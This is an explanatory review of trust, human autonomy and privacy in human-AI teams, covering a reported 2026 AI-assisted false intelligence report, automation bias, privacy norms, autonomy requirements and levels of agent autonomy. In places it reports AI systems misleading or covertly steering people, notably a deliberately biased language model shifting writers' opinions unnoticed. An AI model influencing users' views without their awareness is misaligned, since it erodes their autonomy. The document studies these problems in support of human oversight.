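# Trust, human autonomy and privacy in human-AI teams

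## What a human-AI team is, and what trust, autonomy and privacy mean in it

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose actions on a shared task depend on each other. A radiologist who reads scans alongside a detection program works in such a team. So does an office worker who hands a week's correspondence to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input along the way. Research on these teams grew out of human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Researchers ask whether people trust a system as much as it deserves, whether they keep real control of their own work and, more recently, how much the system needs to know about its users.

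A case from 2026 shows why a person's formal control over a decision may mean little. That spring, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and reported that an AI system had helped to produce the claim.

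*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at a special operations command queried an AI chatbot, using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other intelligence product. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. According to the CNN text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report and discovered the chatbot's part in it only just before the planned operation. They called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war."

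The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that nothing in the material the senators released independently establishes what happened.

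If CNN's sources are right, people held authority at every step. An analyst chose the question and issued the answer as intelligence, and officers planned the boarding. The Pentagon already had principles requiring personnel to exercise appropriate judgement over AI, though CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI systems produce. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts the episode with the usual picture of a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. People who use that phrase tend to imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov doubted the machine at once, whereas in 2026 the doubt came late, from officials further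 down the line, though a human check still stopped the operation.

### Tool or teammate

Psychology's standard definition of a team comes from Eduardo Salas and colleagues, who in 1992 described it as people who interact dynamically, interdependently and adaptively toward a common goal that they value. Members depend on each other, so each adjusts to what the others have just done. A spreadsheet is a tool rather than a team member, because its user decides when each operation starts and its formulas give the same result whoever is typing.

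Researchers have long disputed whether a machine can be a member of a team in this sense. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Gary Klein and colleagues (2004) treated making machines team members as an engineering goal. They argued that to work as a team player, a machine must be predictable to its human partners, accept direction from them, and help maintain common ground, the shared knowledge that lets each party interpret the other's actions. On this view, designers can use team research to decide what to build, such as ways for the machine to signal its intentions or warn that it is nearing its limits.

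Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), rejects the teammate metaphor. He argues that designers who try to build a teammate copy human traits and neglect what machines do differently and better, and that users start to hold the machine, rather than its makers and operators, responsible for outcomes. He would rather give people very powerful tools. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object on conceptual grounds that collaborators set their goals jointly, while a manufactured system has the goals its designers gave it.

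Part of this disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. Researchers at BritCHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, distinguished what a system can do, how people experience it, and what responsibilities it should have. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot could do some of a junior analyst's work, since it drew on two kinds of source and reached a conclusion. No one has reported whether the analyst experienced it as a colleague or as a search box. A chatbot cannot answer to an inspector general, so the duty to verify the cargo stayed with the analyst and the command, however capable or friendly the software seemed.

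Shneiderman's warning is therefore stronger on responsibility than on capability. Many current systems adjust to their operators and act between instructions, and the people who work with them need to coordinate with them. Calling the arrangement a team describes that coordination, without giving the machine the status of a colleague or reducing the person's accountability.

### Two meanings of autonomy

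Engineers use "autonomy" for a machine's capacity to operate without direct human control. A clearer name for this is "level of automation", which covers how much of a task the machine does and how much it does without human approval. Some engineers also use "autonomy" for the machine itself, which is why much of the older literature is about "human-autonomy teaming". In ethics and medicine, the word refers to human autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own work by their own competent judgement and values, though philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that requires.

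Human autonomy often does not fall as the level of automation rises. A surgeon who hands all scheduling to software, checks the result when she likes and can overrule it has lost nothing that matters to her judgement. In the ship case, by contrast, the level of automation was low, because the chatbot answered only when someone asked and launched nothing by itself. Yet for a time its answer replaced the judgement of everyone who later acted on it.

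The idea of human-autonomy integration also starts from the engineer's meaning of autonomy. Ufuk Topcu and colleagues wrote *Assured Autonomy* (2020) for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that sets out research agendas, after workshops that began in October 2019. The report examined assurance, or justified confidence that an autonomous system will behave as it should, in vehicles, hospitals, factories and defence. It treated how people and these systems fit together as part of the problem, because an operator who misreads a system that works properly can still cause an accident. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, went further and made the whole team of people and machines the thing to design and test.

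### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Most later researchers use this definition. Someone who has already worked out an answer by hand doesn't need to trust the calculator, and trust isn't needed when a mistake would have no consequences.

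Three neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with it:

- Trustworthiness belongs to the system. It is how well the system in fact does what people trust it to do.
- Reliance is behaviour: acting on the system's output, or leaving a task to it.
- Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness, case by case.

Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may rely on a system they distrust because their workload leaves them no choice, or ignore one they trust because they are more confident in their own skill. Reliance also affects trust. People learn what a system can do by using it, so an operator who distrusts it from the start and never uses it gathers no evidence that might change their mind.

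People base their trust in a system on different kinds of evidence, which Lee and See grouped as performance, process and purpose. Performance is the system's record of results. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. An operator who knows only the record has little basis for deciding whether to trust the system when conditions change, because good results under the old conditions may not predict results under the new ones.

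Lee and See also separated calibration, the overall match between trust and capability, from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between situations where the system is better and worse. Suppose an AI assistant classifies cargo from 1,000 ship manifests. It is right 95 per cent of the time on 800 standard electronic forms and half the time on 200 incomplete ones, so it gets 860 correct, or 86 per cent. An operator who treats every answer as 86 per cent likely to be right is correct about the average but doesn't know which answers to check. If she accepts them all, 140 errors get through. If she learns that the incomplete forms are the weak spot and checks only those, and her checks catch every mistake, 40 errors remain. Her average estimate of the system is the same in both cases, but in the second she can tell where it is less reliable.

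In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it or lets it bias a decision. For example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite navigation lost the signal and began to estimate the ship's position from speed and heading. The crew kept steering by the display for more than a day, and the ship ended up about 17 miles off course. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Frequent false alarms are a common cause, because people learn to silence them. Abuse is when designers and managers introduce automation without regard for its effect on the people who must work with it, so some of the blame shifts from the operator to them. A command that tells its analysts to adopt chatbots quickly,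 but gives them no procedure for checking the answers, is partly responsible for the misuse that follows.

Misuse can also lead to disuse. According to IANS, the senators warned in their letter that AI errors could weaken the confidence of the public and foreign partners in American intelligence. An ally who has read about the Chinese ship may discount the next report even if it is correct.

Keating calls the ship case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. That may well be right, but CNN's sources described only the analyst's reliance on the chatbot, whose answer the analyst passed on. Trust is an inference from that. The analyst may have believed the answer, been short of time, or expected someone further along to check it, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. The officers who received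 the report relied on an AI system without knowing it. Any trust they had was in the report's format and the command that issued it, and they could not calibrate their trust in a system they did not know was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but she thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

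### Privacy as appropriate flow

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argued that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions of transfer, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty. People often equate privacy with secrecy or with control over their own data, but neither definition works well in a team, where colleagues must share information constantly and few employees can refuse their employer's software.

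In a hypothetical control room, an operator wears an eye tracker so that an AI assistant can hold back routine messages when she is overloaded. The tracker is the sender, the assistant is the recipient and she is the subject. The type of information is her gaze and an estimate of her workload. The conditions are that the assistant uses the data only to time its messages and deletes them when the shift ends. If her manager has the workload estimates saved and brings them to her annual appraisal, the recipient and the conditions change. That change alone breaches the norms under which she put on the tracker, even though the data and the subject are the same and nothing has leaked outside the company.

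This is hard to apply at work because employers write many of the norms. A company could announce on the first day that all tracking data feeds into appraisals, then claim that the flow fits its setting. But Nissenbaum does not treat existing norms as decisive. A departure from them is a warning sign, and the further test is whether a flow serves the purposes of the setting and treats the people in it fairly. The purpose of the control room is safe operation. An operator who knows that signs of strain will count against her has a reason to hide them, which makes the room less safe. People can still disagree about how the test applies, particularly to new sensors for which no customs exist yet, but it focuses the disagreement on who receives the data and under what conditions.

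### Where the aims conflict

The eye tracker also shows how support for the operator can reduce her privacy. An assistant that adapts to her workload has to estimate it from her body and behaviour, such as where she looks, how quickly she responds and perhaps her heart rate. Finer adaptation generally takes more of this data. She could set the assistant's level by hand without being monitored, but then she has one more task when she is busiest.

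Trust and human autonomy conflict less visibly. If a system is nearly always right, its operator has good reason to stop checking it. Each skipped check is sensible on its own, but over months the person may stop judging the cases at all and lose the skill to do so. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". The trade publication Defense One (2026) reported Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender", and Defense One reported that it extended to answers users knew were wrong. Citing the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, Keating describes how personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10 per cent of the time.

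The Lavender case, as *+972 Magazine* reported it, is one of overreliance, and better-calibrated trust would help. But calibration does not remove the conflict between trust and autonomy. If an AI system is more accurate than its operator in every kind of case, an operator with perfectly calibrated trust will accept every answer, and their own judgement will play no part in the work. Whether that is a loss depends on what the judgement was for. It may not be a loss in sorting routine mail. But a person decides whether to board a foreign ship partly so that someone weighs the consequences and answers for them, and a system's record of identifying cargo accurately does not meet that need.

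Oversight can intrude on privacy too. To learn how the false report happened, officials had to find out how the analyst had used the chatbot. A log of every query would make that quick, but it would also let any supervisor read an analyst's half-formed questions and mistakes. Analysts who expect to be read this way may ask fewer questions. Contextual integrity suggests a narrower rule that lets investigators open the log after an error but bars line managers from browsing it.

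## Stating what human autonomy requires of the system

Many AI guidelines include the principle "respect human autonomy", which is impossible to check as stated. To make it checkable, a design team has to decide what would count as a loss of autonomy in a particular job, then name something they could observe if that loss happened. An example of an easily checked requirement is a rule that bars line managers from browsing an analyst's chatbot log, because someone can look up who opened the file. Philosophers and psychologists have written a great deal about losses of autonomy but much less about how to observe them.

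### Norms for machines

Respect is something people owe to one another, so a program that ignores its user's wishes is not being disrespectful. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, address this with "ought-to-be" norms. A clock has no duty to tell the time, but it ought to be such that people can read the time from it, and it is defective if they can't. Its maker has a duty to build it properly, and its seller has a duty to warn customers if it is unreliable. Similarly, an AI system ought to be such that it does not obstruct human autonomy, and designers, sellers, users and legislators share the duty of making it so.

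To work out what the norms should contain, Laitinen and Sahlgren ask what duties a person would have in the machine's place. They arrive at eight kinds of violation:

- direct interference
- coercion
- manipulation
- nudging, or steering people with cues in their surroundings
- paternalism
- encouraging people to defer instead of forming their own judgement
- treating people as incapable of governing themselves
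- imposing labels on people that they reject

Each kind of influence has a matching norm. *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen's plainer guide for designers, gives the example of a recommender system with no opt-out and no meaningful alternatives, which it classes as coercion. Its norm for nudging is that someone can declare the influence openly when asked, and that the person nudged can accept it. A prescribing screen that lists one drug first meets this norm if a doctor who asks why gets a true answer she finds acceptable. The screen fails the norm if the drug is listed first because of a marketing contract.

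Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold that autonomy requires developed capacities, the exercise of those capacities in practice, respect from others and self-respect. All of these depend on outside resources such as money, legal rights and information. An employee with ten seconds for each case has little autonomy even if her override button is well designed, so a specification has to cover staffing and workload as well as software.

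### Autonomy in one line of work

A person can be in control of her life overall and still lose control of one part of it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) therefore focuses on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill. It consists of skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authentic value-formation, which is the capacity to form values and preferences there that are genuinely one's own.

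Decision support can damage competence immediately, because most AI systems give no sign when they are failing. Radiologists learn to recognise what spoils an MRI scan, and they pause the machine if they see that a patient has stopped holding their breath. But an AI system working outside its scope usually produces an answer that looks like any other, so its user loses what psychologists call metacognition, the sense of certainty or doubt that people use to judge when to slow down and think. Competence can also fade through disuse over months or years.

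Buijsman and colleagues are sceptical that explanations of a system's outputs are the remedy, citing experiments in which current explanation techniques did not help people reject wrong outputs or predict what a system would do next. They prefer "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt a particular output. One kind is a warning that a case looks unlike the system's training data. Another is evidence that supports a different conclusion but that the system cannot take into account. For example, NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids, screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that the prescription came from a vet would let the doctor discount it. Buijsman and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown defeaters to work in practice, so a hospital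 that installs them should test them.

Buijsman and colleagues also propose changing the person's role. People whose main task is to catch a machine's rare mistakes find it hard to stay attentive, and they get little practice. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and a suspicion from either could lead to further tests. Screening was more sensitive than with the usual two radiologists, and the remaining radiologist still read scans as before. Where work can't be divided this way, they recommend regular practice without the system.

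Damage to values is harder to notice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased towards one side. Participants' posts tended to reflect the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. According to Buijsman and colleagues, only 10 per cent of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it contradicted it. In another experiment, on classifying medical images, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making more errors after they stopped using it.

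Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it and judge whether it fits who they are. They recommend "positive friction", such as a pause or question that prompts reflection, and systems that adapt to their users' values. Their concern about professional values goes beyond the evidence, since the experiments measured opinions and errors shortly after a single exposure. A system that adapts to a doctor's values will also adapt to her prejudices, and it needs information about her, which Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy problem.

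### Psychological needs and personal values

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory to explain motivation and well-being. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs. *Self++*, a 2026 design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, summarises them as autonomy (acting in ways one endorses), competence (being effective and gaining skill) and relatedness (connection with others). *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (Calvo, Peters and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to AI design and found the effects of digital products on autonomy "neither straightforward nor consistent".

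Supporting human autonomy requires help that changes with the user. *Self++* (2026) points out that fixed assistance becomes either intrusive, which frustrates autonomy, or insufficient, which frustrates competence. The requirements should also specify which decisions the person keeps. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) compares two ways of writing software with AI. A programmer who accepts or rejects suggestions line by line keeps the small choices, while the suggestions narrow the larger ones. A programmer who hands the job to an AI agent keeps control of the strategy but not of how the agent carries it out. Either programmer could call their arrangement autonomous, so a requirement that "the user stays in control" gives a designer almost no guidance unless it names the decisions the user keeps.

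Relatedness is easy to leave out of a technical specification. For example, if an AI system sends prescription queries straight to doctors, a hospital pharmacist may keep all her formal authority but lose the phone calls through which she and the doctors learned how much to rely on each other.

*Decomposing Autonomy* (Talypova, Vesic and colleagues, 2026), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, borrows a distinction from political philosophy between negative liberty, the absence of interference, and positive liberty, the power to pursue one's own ends. In the study, 194 people read scenarios in which AI managed communication for the sake of productivity. Positive liberty predicted whether they intended to use the system. Negative liberty predicted their sense of agency, the experience of controlling events through one's own actions, but slightly reduced their willingness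 to use the system, which suggests that more freedom from interference is not always welcome.

Philipp Wintersberger, one of the authors, gives the example of a virtual secretary that tells callers he is unavailable. It restricts both him and his callers. Someone who values calm will welcome this, but someone who puts work first may find it infuriating. In *Human autonomy and AI*, a news article from her Austrian university, IT:U, Dinara Talypova says people are "ready to sacrifice some kind of freedom" when it helps them reach their goal. Designers who take this seriously would find out what users want to protect before adding more settings.

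However, the participants were imagining situations, and willingness to use a system is weak evidence of autonomy because people may be happy with a system that is steering them. A claim by Hendriks and colleagues about critical care has a similar problem. As summarised in *Respecting Human Autonomy through Human-Centered AI* (Väänänen, Sankaran and colleagues, 2021), they claim that doctors keep their autonomy even when decision support changes their decisions, if the results fit their own and their patients' goals and values. That is plausible while the values come from the doctors and patients, but the fit is weak evidence of autonomy if the system has been shaping those values unnoticed.

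### Authority, the feeling of control and influence

Much of the confusion about control at work comes from conflating three things. Formal authority is what the rules and software allow a person to decide. The feeling of control is her sense that she is deciding. Influence is whether a different judgment on her part would have changed the outcome.

Doctors who use NarxCare have the authority to prescribe against its advice, but much less influence than that authority suggests. Buijsman and colleagues report that the system labels doctors who prescribe more than it advises as overprescribers, who then risk losing their licence or even prosecution. The writers in Jakesch's study were free to type anything, but most were unaware that the model might be influencing them. People can also feel less in control while their authority stays the same. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange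 by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people who replied to emails by answering an AI system's questions reported less agency and control than when they wrote unaided or prompted the AI themselves.

Each of the three therefore needs its own test. An auditor can check authority by reading the permissions and finding out what happens to people who use them. A tester can check influence by planting a wrong answer in the system and seeing whether the person rejects it. The feeling is the hardest to measure, and psychologists have tried to do so without asking people directly.

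### Intentional binding

In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people deliberately do something that has an effect, such as pressing a key that sounds a tone, they perceive the time between the action and the effect as shorter than it really was. Researchers call this intentional binding. They measure it by asking people to read the time of each event off a fast-moving clock or to estimate the interval between the two, and many treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger feeling of control.

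Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied the measure to aircraft automation. Thirteen people at the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the software flagged the conflict, and someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The experiment had four levels of automation:

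- The participant chose, set and engaged the heading.
- The computer chose it, and the participant set and engaged it.
- The computer chose and set it, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, participants saw a message showing whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. They estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

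With each increase in automation, the estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person (−0.84 on average). At the shortest delay, though, the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

Participants pressed the button at three of the four levels, and the most useful result for designers is that the delay after the press seemed longer when the computer had already chosen or set the heading. A person who only approves what a machine has prepared may feel less in control than one who has worked out the answer, even though both press the same button. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes a related experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives and weakest when they had only one.

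The study had only thirteen participants, none of them pilots, which limits what it can show about cockpits, and each correlation rests on only four points. At full automation, participants also timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of their own key press, so that condition differed in more than its level of automation. More fundamentally, binding may not measure control at all. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found comparable binding without any intended action, and suggests that people's perception of cause and effect more likely explains it. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* describes evidence on both sides, including some studies in which adults showed stronger binding for their own actions than for actions they watched.

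*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two experiments suggesting that people's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of it. In the second experiment, 50 people played a simple online game. They pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way to win or lose points. In one condition they chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other they pressed the spacebar and the computer chose at random.

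In both conditions, participants showed binding between their key press and the voice but none between the voice and the ghost's movement. By that measure, they did not feel that they controlled the outcome. When Didion and colleagues asked them, however, those who had picked the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, and those who had pressed the spacebar mostly said they had not. These answers were accurate, but the binding measure did not distinguish between the two conditions. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should prompt them to reflect, because the immediate feeling of control is not enough. An office worker who gives an AI agent a specific instruction is likewise better able to recognise the result as hers than one who clicks "handle this". A left-or-right game is very different from office work, but the distinction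 is easy to build into an interface.

In a specification, binding is better suited to comparing prototypes than to deciding whether a system passes. Questionnaires are simpler. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used six questions and noted doubts about whether implicit measures predict how people fare with a system.

### Objections

Designers can specify what autonomy requires of a system even though the term is vague. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023) found that researchers in human-computer interaction use "autonomy" and "agency" for a wide range of things, including the sense of control, material independence and identity, and that it is unclear whether these uses are compatible. But a team can still list the ways a particular system could take over a particular person's judgement, just as engineers can list the ways a saw could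 hurt someone and fit a guard without a complete theory of safety.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, observe that having to stop at red lights hardly counts as a loss of autonomy, whereas a restriction on religious freedom is a grave one, because religion matters more in people's lives. Measurement cannot settle which of a pharmacist's decisions can be restricted with little loss of autonomy, because that is a question of value. A written specification at least shows pharmacists what someone has decided, so that they can object.

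A different objection is that people may freely choose to hand work over. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that deliberate, uncoerced delegation can be an exercise of autonomy, particularly when it frees time for more meaningful work. Buijsman and colleagues would not object to a programmer losing fluency if the programmer does better work with AI. People also delegate selectively. The 448 developers surveyed in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) gave AI less freedom on tasks they identified with.

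Delegating decisions to the system respects a person's autonomy only if that person chose to delegate and can still take the decisions back. Luciano Floridi and colleagues call the power to decide which decisions to take "meta-autonomy". When an employer switches on automatic approval, the employer has made the choice, not the employee. An employee who no longer has the skill or the colleagues to take the work back has lost the choice, even if automatic approval can still be switched off. Professionals also make decisions on behalf of others. A patient still has an interest in whether anyone checks a prescription, even if the pharmacist wants to delegate the check.

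The most serious objection is that protecting autonomy can reduce safety or accuracy. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick while software blended in its own commands, at levels from none to full. More automation made the arm's path shorter and more efficient but weakened people's sense of agency, or feeling of control. Agency scores and path length had a correlation of 0.52. Yet in some trials with high automation, the arm moved almost optimally and the person's agency score stayed above neutral. The trade-off holds on average, but good design can soften it. The study also measured only the feeling of control, and people can lose that feeling without losing anything they value.

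Safety and autonomy sometimes do conflict, as when automation overrides a pilot to prevent a crash. Laitinen and Sahlgren set out four conditions for interfering with people for their own good: the person would otherwise face substantial, preventable harm; the interference is highly likely to prevent it; the benefits outweigh the risks; and no less restrictive measure would work. Most safety overrides at work protect someone other than the person overridden, which makes them easier to justify, but the same conditions help limit their scope.

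Arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Software that blocks every daily order would prevent this known mistake, but it would also block the cancer regimens that call for daily doses. A block that the pharmacist can lift by confirming the cancer diagnosis gives nearly the same protection with less interference, so the absolute block fails the last condition.

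### A specification for a hospital pharmacist

In this invented example, a hospital installs an AI order checker that compares each prescription with the patient's record, including weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. It marks the order "clear" or "query" and sometimes suggests a change. A pharmacist then decides whether to release the drug. The hospital and its pharmacists agree on six requirements. The figures are also invented, and a real hospital would set its own.

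| Requirement | Observation that would show a breach |
|---|---|
| **Authority.** The pharmacist can hold, change or release an order against the checker's advice, without penalty. Any exception is on a published list of safety stops. | Rejecting advice takes more steps than accepting it, a pharmacist's disagreement rate appears in her appraisal, or the software blocks an order for a reason that is not on the list. |
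| **Failure signals.** The checker warns when a patient is unlike those in the hospital's tests or when the record lacks a key fact. | Testers enter 50 such orders, and at least one comes back "clear" with no warning. |
| **Influence.** The pharmacist still catches errors that the checker misses. | In a practice queue, pharmacists catch a smaller share of the errors marked "clear" than they catch of similar errors when working alone. |
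| **Specific decisions.** For listed high-risk drugs, the pharmacist records her own dose and reason before she sees the checker's advice. | The log shows that someone released one of these drugs without an entry, or released several with one click. |
| **Values.** Pharmacists' standards in matters of discretion, such as how much sedation to accept for pain relief, change only for reasons they can give. | Every six months pharmacists judge the same set of cases unaided. Their answers have moved towards the checker's defaults, and they cannot say why. |
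| **Chosen delegation.** Within the law, the pharmacists decide which routine orders the checker may clear alone, and can take a category back during the same shift. | A category became automatic without a pharmacist's recorded decision, or a trial withdrawal fails because too few staff are on duty to check the orders. |

The test of influence can reveal a loss that overall accuracy does not show. Suppose a practice queue contains 20 errors of similar difficulty, and a pharmacist working alone catches 14 of them, or 70 per cent. With the checker she catches 17: the 16 it flags and one of the four it marks "clear". At her unaided rate she would have caught about three of those four, so she has largely stopped checking the orders that the software passes. The hospital might decide that 17 is good enough, but the total would not show that it had nearly lost its second safeguard. Results from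 one pharmacist and four errors could easily mislead, so the hospital would pool results across the department, which also keeps individual scores away from managers.

The test of values is the hardest to interpret. Pharmacists' answers may shift because a new guideline has come out or a persuasive colleague has joined. The hospital could compare their answers with those of pharmacists elsewhere who follow the same guidelines but don't use the checker. Even then, someone has to judge whether pharmacists "cannot say why" their answers shifted, and people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A shift should therefore lead to a discussion of the checker's defaults before anyone declares a breach.

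The table sets no minimum score for the feeling of control, but the hospital could still ask about it in a short questionnaire and compare the answers with the other test results. If pharmacists feel sidelined but still catch the checker's mistakes, the interface or the workload probably needs attention. If they feel fully in control but miss its mistakes, the problem is more urgent, because they have no reason to report it.

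## Dividing the work between person and machine

The hospital in the pharmacy example had already decided that software would check every order and a pharmacist would release it. It could instead have let the software release routine orders alone, used a formula to combine the pharmacist's judgement with the software's, or hired another pharmacist rather than use the software. This choice is worth testing separately, because experiments often find that a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone.

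### Levels and functions

Engineers first described the division of work as a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer lists the options, then narrows them, then recommends one. Around the middle, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, or unless she vetoes it in time. Near the top, it acts first and informs her afterwards, and at the tenth level it decides and acts without regard to her.

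A single scale implies that every gain in automation costs the person some control. But a job has parts, and a designer can automate some of them heavily and others hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions, each with its own level. In the pharmacy they would look like this:

- **Acquiring information:** collecting the patient's kidney results and list of medicines.
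- **Analysing it:** working out that the dose is high for those kidneys.
- **Deciding:** choosing between a lower dose and a different drug.
- **Acting:** changing the order and releasing it.

A hospital could automate almost all of the information gathering and leave the decisions to its pharmacist. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each such choice first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

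The choice of which function to automate matters in practice. In an experiment with a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people benefited most when the system carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload and raised their awareness of the situation, but barely improved results. Performance was significantly worse when person and system drew up the options jointly than when either did so alone. A demonstration under normal conditions would therefore favour automating the actions and would not reveal the main drawback, which is poorer recovery when the automation fails.

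### Levels for AI agents

Sheridan and Verplank's scale suits a machine that makes one decision at a time, but an AI agent may make hundreds during a job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same agent, tools and request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

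| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Suggests searches, summaries and code as the user works | Plans and directs everything |
| **Collaborator** | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| **Consultant** | Plans and does the research, asking for advice along the way | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
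| **Approver** | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on a consequential step | Supplies what is missing, approves or rejects |
| **Observer** | Delivers the finished report | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues call these levels of autonomy, using the word in its engineering sense. Their main claim is that the level is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can stop for advice before every step, and a program that can only do arithmetic can run all day unsupervised. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

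In testing, an agent's autonomy is harder to separate from its ability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding help step by step until it reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs determines its level of autonomy. But an agent may need help because its designers told it to ask or because it can't finish alone, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. To tell which, a buyer would have to read the record of what the agent asked for and why.

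### Assistance, combination and routing

Levels describe who acts, but not how two judgements about the same case become one answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three workflows. In assistance, by far the most common, the person sees the AI's output and then decides, as a radiologist does with detection software. In combination, a formula merges the two answers, as when astronomers merged volunteers' classifications with a neural network's to find supernovae. In routing, which the technical literature calls "learning to defer", a rule sends each case to either the person or the machine. When online platforms moderate content, for example, a model removes obviously prohibited posts and people judge the ambiguous ones.

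A standard way to combine a model's prediction with a person's judgement is to multiply the model's probability for each possible answer by the chance that the person would have said what she did if that answer were true. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a model gives a skin lesion an 80 per cent chance of being malignant, or odds of 4 to 1. A doctor who is right 85 per cent of the time, whether lesions are malignant or benign, also says it is malignant. Her answer multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which raises the probability to nearly 96 per cent.

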